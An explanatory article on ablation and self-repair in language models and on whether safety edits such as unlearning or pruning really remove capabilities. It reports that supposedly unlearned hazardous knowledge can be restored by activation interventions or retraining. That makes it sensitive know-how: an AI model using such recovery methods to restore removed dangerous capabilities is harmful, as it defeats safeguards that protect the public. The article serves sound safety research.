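# Predicting whether a neural network will recover an ablated capability

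## Ablation, compensation and recovery

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network. Researchers observe what the network does without that part to learn what the part contributes. Developers of language models could also use ablation to remove a dangerous ability, such as expert knowledge of pathogens, if they can find the parts that hold it and delete them before releasing the model. Such a deletion, meant to be permanent, is a safety edit. Both uses rely on an ability disappearing along with the parts that produced it. This sometimes happens, but in other cases the remaining parts compensate immediately, or the ability returns when somebody trains the network further. It is hard to tell in advance which will happen.

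A well-studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 small units called attention heads. Three of these, the name-mover heads, seemed to perform the decisive last step, copying the right name into the prediction. In a separate test of copying, all three scored above 95%, while an average head scored under 20%. When the researchers disabled all three at once, the model's margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5%.

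Other heads that do not normally do the copying had taken it over, and Wang and colleagues identified the eight most influential of these backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same case again and found that the margin changed by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. (The 2022 study started from a margin of 3.56, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.) The 2026 paper also found that disabling the three name-movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from disabling each head alone.

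### Inside a language model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The network is a stack of layers, 12 in this case. For each token it carries along a list of numbers, the residual stream, which works as a running sum. Every layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in:

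stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads (12 in GPT-2 small). Heads move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately and consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and adds to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and converts it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. The margin in the example above is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". "Component" means any separable part: a layer, a head, a neuron, a direction in the stream or a set of weights.

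Since the final list is a sum, one can calculate how much each component adds to a logit with all the others held fixed. This is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when someone alters the component and lets everything after it respond. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. The total effect would be expected to be at least as large, because later components that depended on the missing one should work worse without it.

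Activations are the numbers a network computes afresh for each text it processes. Weights are the numbers fixed by training that determine how each layer transforms its input. A change to activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it, while a change to weights stays in the model file, including the copies people download when a developer releases an open-weight model.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

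An ablation replaces a component's output with something that doesn't depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on some other text. All three completely remove the component's information about the current input. Adding random noise to the output removes only part of that information, which is why *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes adding noise separately.

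*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Later components may rely on its average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, perhaps for this reason, and switched to means. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which removed a head's information about who was who but kept its information about sentence structure. Resample ablation uses values that really occur in the network but gives noisier results. McGrath and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over 15 alternative prompts.

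In transformers, zero ablation is usually the most damaging of these. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) suggests that this is because all components share one stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones into states unlike those they normally operate in. In image classifiers, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. The choice of ablation can also change how much the network seems to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that zero-ablating one head of a small model could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been contributing to it.

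These details matter for safety edits because deleting a component's weights has the same effect as zero-ablating it on every input. Someone who uses mean ablation to forecast the effect of a deletion is probably studying a milder intervention than the deletion itself.

### Two kinds of recovery

Immediate compensation is the part of an ablation's expected damage that other components offset in the same forward pass (a single run from input to output). No weights change, so the compensating components were already in the trained network. The eight extra heads in GPT-2 small are backup components, which matter little in the intact network and much more once the name-movers are gone. Wang and colleagues also found two heads that push against the right name. Such a component is a counterweight. When what it opposes is removed, it can push back less, so the score falls by less than expected.

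Relearning is the return of a removed capability through further training, which changes the edited network's weights. The outcome depends on the training data. Forget data are examples of the capability that the edit should remove, and retain data are examples of what the network should still do. Recovery time is the number of training steps or tokens the edited network needs to reach a stated performance on the removed capability.

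Overcoming immediate compensation is little evidence that an edit will withstand further training. Immediate compensation, if there is any, appears the first time someone runs the edited model on the task. If the model fails the task, the edit has overcome any such compensation, at least on the tested prompts. Further training can still strengthen weak remnants of the capability or build a new route to the same answers.

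*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making a Llama model with 3 billion parameters forget facts about invented authors. One was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a widely used method that trains the model to produce scrambled internal activations on the forget data. The other was pruning, which set selected weights to zero. Right after the edit, RMU looked slightly better on a score of how much forgotten material the model still produced, at 0.054 against 0.068 for pruning. Both were close to the 0.064 of a model that had never seen the facts. After further training on a mixture of forget and retain data, the score rose by 0.700 for the RMU model but by only 0.079 for the pruned model, a difference that the first scores did not predict. However, the pruned model had scored lower than the RMU model on everything else before the retraining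 (0.499 against 0.664).

The inference also fails in the other direction. The backups in GPT-2 small preserve the behaviour without any training, and disabling them along with the name-movers does heavy damage. But Gong and colleagues kept the weights frozen throughout, so their result doesn't show how quickly training would rebuild the copying.

### Safety edits and what "removed" means

When a developer reports that an edit has removed a capability, the weakest reading is that the model no longer displays it and answers ordinary test questions wrongly or refuses them. A stronger reading is that the capability is no longer usable, meaning that nobody can elicit it from the edited weights by rephrasing questions or manipulating activations. The developer could also mean that the model would be slow to relearn the capability.

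A model can easily stop displaying knowledge that it still has. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports unlearning methods that reach 0% accuracy on the data to be forgotten while the information remains fully restorable. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Intervening only on activations brought an "unlearned" model's accuracy back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. The intervention did not change the weights, so the unlearned model must still have contained the knowledge.

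*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting reversible if retraining almost restores the original performance and irreversible if a large deficit persists. This definition is useful for a fixed amount of retraining. With enough data, though, even a network that never had the capability can acquire it, so no edit can make relearning impossible. Recovery time is therefore more informative than whether the network recovers, and it should be compared with the time a network that never saw the material needs to learn the capability. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose a similar standard in *Position*. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for edits that make a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained without the forget data, and they argue that much of the literature tests only whether the model fails to give an answer.

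How much of a capability an edit can remove depends partly on the kind of edit. **Pruning** sets selected weights or neurons to zero. Chen and colleagues' method compares how strongly the inputs to each weight respond to forget data and to retain data, then deletes large weights that matter mainly for the forget data. The deleted weights no longer contribute, but the capability may also have depended on other weights. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, pruning a 14-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy from 58% to 43%, and training on retain data did not restore it. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a good part of the knowledge was probably never removed. Accuracy on a broad exam of general knowledge also fell, from 79% to 67%.

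**Removing a direction** rests on the idea that a concept can correspond to one particular combination of activation values. If *z* is the activation and *v* the direction (with length 1), the edit computes *z* − (*z*·*v*)*v*, which leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tested this in tiny networks that reproduce colours, after training them to keep "red" in a known place. Subtracting the direction during use damaged the reproduction of red but not of the other colours reported. Anyone who holds the weights can reverse this edit by leaving out the subtraction, so it achieves non-display at most. Zeroing the weights into and out of the red dimension was permanent, but it also damaged cyan, which depended on the same dimension. The deletion affected red alone only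 after the networks were retrained to keep other colours out of that dimension. Language models are much less orderly than these networks, so a dangerous capability is unlikely to sit so neatly in one dimension.

The remaining approach is to **set parameters aside in advance**, steer the unwanted material into them during training and erase them afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserved certain heads and neurons for this purpose. One experiment deleted Spanish from a bilingual model. Such a deletion can make every Spanish word extremely improbable even if the network still retains knowledge of the language, so the researchers fitted a simple correction to the logits before measuring the loss. In another model, trained on Wikipedia, they erased the part reserved for biology. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to baseline,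 compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained on data strictly filtered to exclude biology and neighbouring subjects also needed 92 million, so by this measure erasure removed biology about as well as strict filtering kept it out.

Reserving parameters from the start requires training a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead add removable sub-networks to an already trained model, move hazardous knowledge into them and cut them out. Some knowledge stays behind in the original parameters, which they clean up with a light round of RMU. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same general strategy to unwanted behaviour that a model learns during reinforcement learning.

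A method that slows relearning can still offer only modest protection. In a stress test in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a model edited with the proposed method scored 58.4% on hazardous biology questions after 100 steps of retraining, compared with 64.5% for a cruder edit. Given a difference of only six points after so little training, the method seems to delay relearning rather than prevent it.

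### Terms from brain injury

Neurologists have faced a similar forecasting problem for much longer. A lesion is an area of damaged tissue, the brain's counterpart to an ablation. Diaschisis is a temporary loss of function in undamaged regions connected to the damaged one. Remapping occurs when tissue takes over a lost function that it did not perform before. A critical period is a limited time when experience or damage has an unusually large and lasting effect. Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts of a system to produce the same function.

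Research on brain injury is a reasonable place to look for hypotheses, because brains and trained networks both spread their functions over many connected units and can keep working after losing some of them. Neuropsychologists have also spent more than a century relating the site of an injury to the abilities that patients lose. Some of the resulting ideas are already in a form that a network experiment could test. *Establishing, versus Maintaining, Brain Function* (2011) varied the size and timing of a lesion in a simulation of motor cortex and found that both affected recovery. *Three cooperative mechanisms required for recovery after brain damage* (2019) models recovery from stroke as the combined effect of separate mechanisms, each with limited effect, which somewhat resembles the split between compensation and relearning. In the other direction, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language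 Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) proposes using damaged language models to test ideas about rehabilitation.

However, the resemblance has limits. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in five models of about a billion parameters each and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the language impairment that can follow brain damage. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but in proportions largely unlike those of human patients. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and clear symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers together.

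## Measuring compensation at the moment of ablation

Researchers can only infer immediate compensation, by checking whether an ablation reduces the model's performance less than expected. They use the component's direct effect as the expected reduction.

### The procedure

First, run the intact model on a text and note the logit of the correct next token and the component's direct effect on it. Then ablate the component, run the model again on the same text and note the new logit. Rushing and Nanda define

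self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the new logit minus the old one and ΔDE is the change in the component's own direct effect. A replacement taken from unrelated text usually contributes almost nothing to the correct token, so ΔDE is close to minus the original direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network made up three fifths of the loss. Other outcomes are possible for the same head:

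| Change in logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |

Downstream breakage means later components relied on the head and work worse without it, much as diaschisis impairs undamaged brain regions. Overcorrection means the model does better on this token without the head. The signs reverse for a head that lowers the correct token's logit. Removing such a head should raise the logit, so negative self-repair means other components cancelled some of the gain.

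The result is a net figure, so if some later components add 0.4 and others lose 0.4, self-repair is zero. The method also works poorly for components that mainly prepare information for others. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. When such a layer is ablated, the formula counts nearly all the damage as breakage and misses any compensation for the lost preparatory work. This is a serious gap for safety edits, because a dangerous capability probably depends on early processing as well as on the final steps that produce the answer.

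### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters, built and trained like Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. For every prompt, they ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer one at a time, then recalculated the direct effects of all the layers after it.

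In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

To measure the effect across all prompts, they added up the changes in the later layers' direct effects and compared the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between loss and response was closest to linear at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how closely the size of the response followed the size of the loss from one prompt to the next, not how much of the loss the model recovered. At every layer past the 13th, the line had a slope below one, so the ablations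 still did some damage.

The evidence for this regularity comes from one model, one kind of question and the removal of whole layers. If it held generally, forecasting immediate compensation would be fairly easy: measure a layer's direct effect, then apply the slope for that depth to predict the total effect of removing the layer.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested smaller ablations on more varied text. They removed individual heads from GPT-2 models, Llama-7B and several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, using up to a million tokens of the general text Pythia was trained on. Most heads contribute noticeably to only a few tokens, so they averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

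Many heads in the later layers of all these model families received partial compensation. The amount varied too much between heads to support a rule such as "70% of a late head's effect comes back". It also varied greatly between tokens for the same head, from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect that showed no clear correlation with how much removing it hurt performance. Compensation was noisy even for single heads, although the researchers had suspected that the scatter in the earlier layer experiments came from removing so much at once.

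An average over many prompts is therefore easier to forecast than the result on any one of them. This matters when a developer tests a safety edit, because performance can drop sharply on average even if the ablation had no effect on some prompts.

### How other components make up the loss

Self-repair can happen when later attention heads take over the ablated component's role, as the backup name-movers do in GPT-2 small. It can also happen through reduced erasure, because some MLP layers in the intact network partly cancel what earlier components have written. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the early component leaves the MLP layer with nothing to cancel. The logit therefore falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the formula gives self-repair of 0.7.

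No component has taken over any work in this second case, although the formula could give the same number for a real takeover. Someone designing a safety edit should treat the two cases differently, because deleting a backup component removes another source of the capability, while deleting a counterweight removes something that was suppressing it.

The mix of mechanisms depends on depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early attention layers, changes in later attention accounted for much more of the response than when they ablated deeper ones. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor. At layer 23, where compensation was most regular, almost all of the response came from reduced erasure, so other heads took over very little.

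Rushing and Nanda traced some of the compensation to individual neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is ablated, a mechanism they call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest single neuron in the final layer made up at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the important neurons change with the prompt, so an editor could not prevent this compensation by deleting a short, fixed list of them. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Perhaps 40% of the neurons in the final layer also shifted slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

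Layers also often erase the output of earlier layers when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between adjacent outputs was about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated.

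They then scaled one layer's output up and down, and the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that output. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer's contribution pointed in the same direction as the missing output. The MLPs did most of the correcting. At least some compensation therefore looks like a by-product of ordinary corrections. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) goes further and attributes compensation in general to opposition present before the ablation.

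### Repair by normalisation

Some of the heads whose ablation Pythia-1B compensated for were in the last layer. The attention and MLP parts of a Pythia layer run in parallel, so no component comes after these heads to compensate for their loss. The only remaining step is the final normalisation, which rescales the stream.

Normalisation divides the stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains counts for more. Let *r* be the final stream and *L* the direction that determines the correct token's logit. Leaving aside constant terms,

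logit = (*r*·*L*) / S

Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by Δ*H* and the factor from S to S′:

new logit = (*r*·*L* + Δ*H*·*L*) / S′

The direct effect uses the original factor, so ΔDE = (Δ*H*·*L*) / S. Replacing *r*·*L* with S·logit and Δ*H*·*L* with S·ΔDE, then subtracting the old logit, gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

The first term is the boost to everything that remains. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the new factor makes slightly larger.

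In an invented example, the correct logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5. The boost is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the loss is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Self-repair is −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29, nearly as much as the 0.3 in the first worked case, even though no other component changed its output.

The ratio tends to exceed one because a head that strongly supports the correct token usually writes in the same direction as much of the rest of the residual stream, so removing the head makes the residual stream vector shorter. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above one 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

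The new factor multiplies every token's logit alike, so it hardly changes their order. It can make the model more confident in its first choice, but it can't by itself restore an answer that the ablation has pushed out of first place. A developer may therefore see a lot of this repair when scoring an edit by logits, but will see little of it when scoring by whether the model answers correctly.

The amount of compensation that comes from normalisation is hard to measure. Rushing and Nanda estimate it at around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, because the raw values varied so widely. They warn that the 30% figure might instead mean that normalisation outweighs the head's whole contribution in about 30% of cases.

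Later work suggests that normalisation plays a smaller role. Gong and colleagues held normalisation at its intact values while ablating the name-movers in GPT-2 small. Their method then distinguished the known backup heads from other heads better, scoring 0.983 instead of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Those backups are therefore not an artefact of rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false questions and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

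Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of score. Rushing and Nanda tracked the logit of a single token, which can be large, whereas Ahmad and colleagues used the margin between two answers. Rescaling boosts a score in proportion to its size, so replacing the logit of 15 in the invented example with a margin of 4 would reduce the boost to 0.08.

Researchers can also remove normalisation from the network. Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned the GPT-2 models until they worked without it, with only a small loss of predictive accuracy. The calculated direct effects are then exact, and any remaining compensation must come from other components. But the fine-tuning may also have changed those components, so the results may not apply to the original models.

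### How the kind of ablation changes the answer

The normalisation formula explains why zero-ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's score in the previous section. The head was in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, so only normalisation could have compensated. Zero ablation can shrink the residual stream considerably, and normalisation then scales up the remaining contributions to the logits. In this case, that boost outweighed the loss of the head's own contribution. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding normalisation fixed.

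The replacement value can also make compensation look smaller than it is. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, an ablation does harm by deleting information that later components needed, and it can do further harm by inserting misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. For instance, replacing a head's output with its output from another sentence may mislead later components about the current one. To reduce spoofing, the paper replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage.

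For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, this optimal constant caused 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the mean, and 18% as much as resampling. All of these replacements delete the same information, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. A researcher who finds damage with one of the standard ablations may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of the replacement value.

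The right measurement depends on its purpose. Spoofing is an error to remove when the goal is to find out what information a component carries. When a safety edit deletes weights, however, the spoofing caused by the zeros is part of the edit's effect, though it may be a fragile part. If a well-chosen constant undoes almost nine tenths of the damage for a typical component, further training could probably undo much of it by adjusting a few constants, without relearning anything about the task.

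Networks may also react similarly to all disturbances of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image model by comparing ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated blocks had computed. Compensation depended on the content of the blocks, not on the size of the disturbance. Language-model experiments would benefit from the same control.

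### Compensation in larger models

The main results on the Hydra effect and on single heads date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models of at most about 7 billion parameters. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They measured the margin between the two names in the name task. In each model they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. This is a fairer comparison than removing the same number of heads from each model, because ten heads contribute very different amounts in different models.

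They split the response into three parts. The first is the release of counterweights, here two heads per model that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. The second is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and the third is normalisation. Subtracting all three from the contribution removed leaves the loss at the output, apart from rounding:

| Model | Contribution removed | Counterweight release | Other components | Normalisation | Loss at output |
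|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models overcorrected slightly and ended up with a larger margin than before ablation. In the three larger models, the margin fell by 54% to 68% of the removed contribution. The change occurs abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The 410M model compensated mainly through counterweights, while the 1B and 1.4B models relied almost entirely on other components.

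The counterweights are fairly easy to explain. They subtracted about 1.1 logits from the margin in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model had much less opposition to release. The other components are harder to explain because helpful responses persisted in the larger models. When the researchers held the 12B model's main compensating heads at their normal outputs, the loss grew by 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all attention heads outside the ablated set and the counterweights was only 0.07.

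Holding both these heads and the counterweights fixed in the 2.8B model raised the loss to 1.77 logits, twice the contribution removed. Compensation seems to have masked substantial breakage in the net figure. The exact amount is uncertain because freezing heads is itself an intervention with further effects.

The researchers also damaged the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to compress a model. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% to 98%. These results come from a single task with templated sentences and only one trained model of each size.

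*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to point the other way. In models of several sizes, it ablated the five strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a passage it has seen earlier in the text. This removed 3.6% to 63.7% of the benefit the models got from repetition. The loss was smallest in two of the larger models, GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%), which the paper describes as extreme cases of compensation.

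The two results may be compatible. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, so five are less than 1% of them, and many others may already have been doing the same work. Under the formula, compensation requires the other components to change what they contribute, so a capability that survives because the ablation missed most of its sources does not demonstrate it. Gupta and colleagues matched the contribution removed, so their study is better evidence about how compensation changes with size. Both studies are reasons for caution when testing a safety edit on a small model first. The larger model may compensate less for losing a given contribution, but deleting the same number of heads may also remove less of the capability.

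### Why networks compensate at all

Compensation for ablation looks like a waste of parameters, since a network in normal use never loses a component. "Interpretability in the Wild", which reported the backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero at each training step, which discourages a network from depending on any one of them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated strongly, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. It might still have encouraged backups in GPT-2.

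The correction between adjacent layers doesn't support the dropout explanation either. It was missing from only two of the seven families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to those models' use of dropout. With two families, the link could easily be a coincidence.

McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, because an update that improves one thing disrupts another. A network with some spare capacity would then lose less performance during training, even if it never needed that capacity afterwards. None of these studies tested this. One could look for components that suddenly fail between checkpoints and see whether others respond as they do to an ablation.

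Rushing and Nanda favour a third explanation, iterative inference, though they call it speculative. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer makes changes that tend to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can correct the same error, and once the first has done so, the others don't need to. If an ablation stops the first head from acting, the error remains and a later head corrects it, so no head has to be a dedicated backup.

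Some evidence fits this well. The "backup" heads in GPT-2 small also copy names on ordinary text, without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name-movers normally receive, they began copying names too. Some heads also contribute less when their input already contains what they would add. Adding the output of one GPT-2 medium head back into its own input reduced its contribution, and adding more reduced it further.

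Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, found that the prediction read from the residual stream improves steadily from layer to layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy. This suggests that not every layer depends on the exact output of the one before, but it shows general robustness rather than compensation specifically.

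Iterative inference does not explain every observation. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads, and heads that attend to the previous token, received no compensation. Some tasks also depend on chains of specialised heads that later layers could not easily replace. The larger Pythia models also compensated less, although one might expect them to compensate more because larger models usually have more layers and heads in which to correct a draft.

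Networks may not compensate for ablation for any single reason. Normalisation repair follows from arithmetic and would occur even in a network with no spare capacity. Counterweights seem to serve a purpose in the intact network. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the margin for the right name rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell, and they suggest that suppression develops to correct this overshoot. In the four models whose training history they could follow, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't establish it. Of the mechanisms measured so far, takeover by other heads most needs an explanation such as iterative inference or damage during training.

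## Identifying the components that will take over

Someone planning to delete part of a network would like to know in advance which other components will compensate. The name task in GPT-2 small is a good test for methods of predicting this, because Wang and colleagues identified both the heads that normally perform the task and the heads that replace them. Two papers from 2026 use the task to support different accounts of compensation. Gong and colleagues look for dormant backups that become active after an ablation, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that the ablation merely releases an opposition already present in the intact network.

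### The name circuit

In the example sentence, Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. At the second "John", several heads attend back to the first "John" or to the word after it, which marks the name as a repeat. Four later heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the three name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

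To find the backups, Wang and colleagues disabled the name-movers and searched again for heads that directly affected the output. They kept the eight that had no other known role and whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four already behave much like name-movers in the intact network. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John". The list is therefore useful for testing other methods, but it isn't definitive.

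Gong and colleagues measured how much of the margin between the two names, 2.57 logits in the intact network, depends on each group:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads alone hurts performance only slightly, but removing both hurts it much more. For random sets of the same size, the loss from removing two sets together is roughly the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Removing all 11 heads still leaves about half of the margin, and the model ranks the right name higher on 71% of prompts.

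Other components must therefore be contributing. Wang and colleagues had already found signs of this when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their 26-head circuit and the full network differently. Removing some of these sets left the two margins up to 3.09 logits apart, compared with a full margin of only 3.56.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, which measures each candidate head twice. The analyst must first specify the primary set, the components whose loss the others might compensate for. Here, the primary set is the three name-movers.

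1. Run the intact network on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Ablate one candidate, measure how far the logits move, and restore it.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits again.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate the candidate as well and measure how far the logits move from those in step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result:

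growth = size of change without the primaries − size of change in the intact network

A dormant backup has little effect in step 2 and a large effect in step 4, so its growth is high. An irrelevant head has little effect in either step, so its growth is near zero. A head that matters equally in both steps also has near-zero growth, because its effect in step 2 is subtracted from its effect in step 4.

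The size of a change takes in the whole vocabulary. If *vᵢ* is the change in the logit of token *i* and *pᵢ* is the probability that the intact network gives this token, then

size = Σ *pᵢ*(*vᵢ* − *v̄*)², where *v̄* = Σ *pᵢvᵢ*

The score is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability and then averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the score, since it wouldn't alter the predictions. The method requires no training and no correct answers for the prompts. Scoring takes about six seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small and six minutes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

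### A network with two routes

An OR gate, which works if either of its inputs does, shows why the second measurement can be necessary. It is also a minimal case of degeneracy, which brains show too. Suppose a toy network adds 2 to the correct logit if either a primary component P or a backup B is present:

logit = 2 × [P + (1 − P) × B]

P and B each equal 1 when present and 0 when ablated. A third component, N, also has an activation of 1 but isn't connected to the output.

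| Component ablated | Loss with P present | Loss with P removed |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 2 |
| N | 0 | 0 |

In the intact network, B and N both have an activation of 1, and ablating either alone changes nothing. The output's rate of change with respect to B is 2 × (1 − P), which is zero while P is present, and its rate of change with respect to N is always zero. Any score calculated only from these three facts about one unit at a time must therefore give B and N the same value, whatever formula it uses, even though B can replace P completely and N cannot replace it at all. Gong and colleagues give this proof.

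The proof assumes a perfectly dormant backup, but real backups are not fully dormant. The eight backups in GPT-2 small directly contribute 0.57 logits to the margin in the intact network and 1.68 after the name-movers are removed. A single-unit score could therefore detect a weak signal from them.

A backup might respond only when several primaries are missing together, such as two particular ones or all three. The difference between the candidate's two effects includes every such interaction, so the analyst doesn't have to test each combination. In the paper, a version of the method that tested only pairs needed twice as many runs and ranked the backups slightly less well.

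### How well the ranking finds backups

The paper scores rankings by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best single-unit score from the intact network, a gradient-based estimate of importance called AtP\*, reached 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time reached 0.603.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing effects before and after the primaries are removed. Using only the effects measured after removal gave a score of 0.758. Applying the same before-and-after subtraction to AtP\* raised its score to 0.938, almost as high as the paper's own method.

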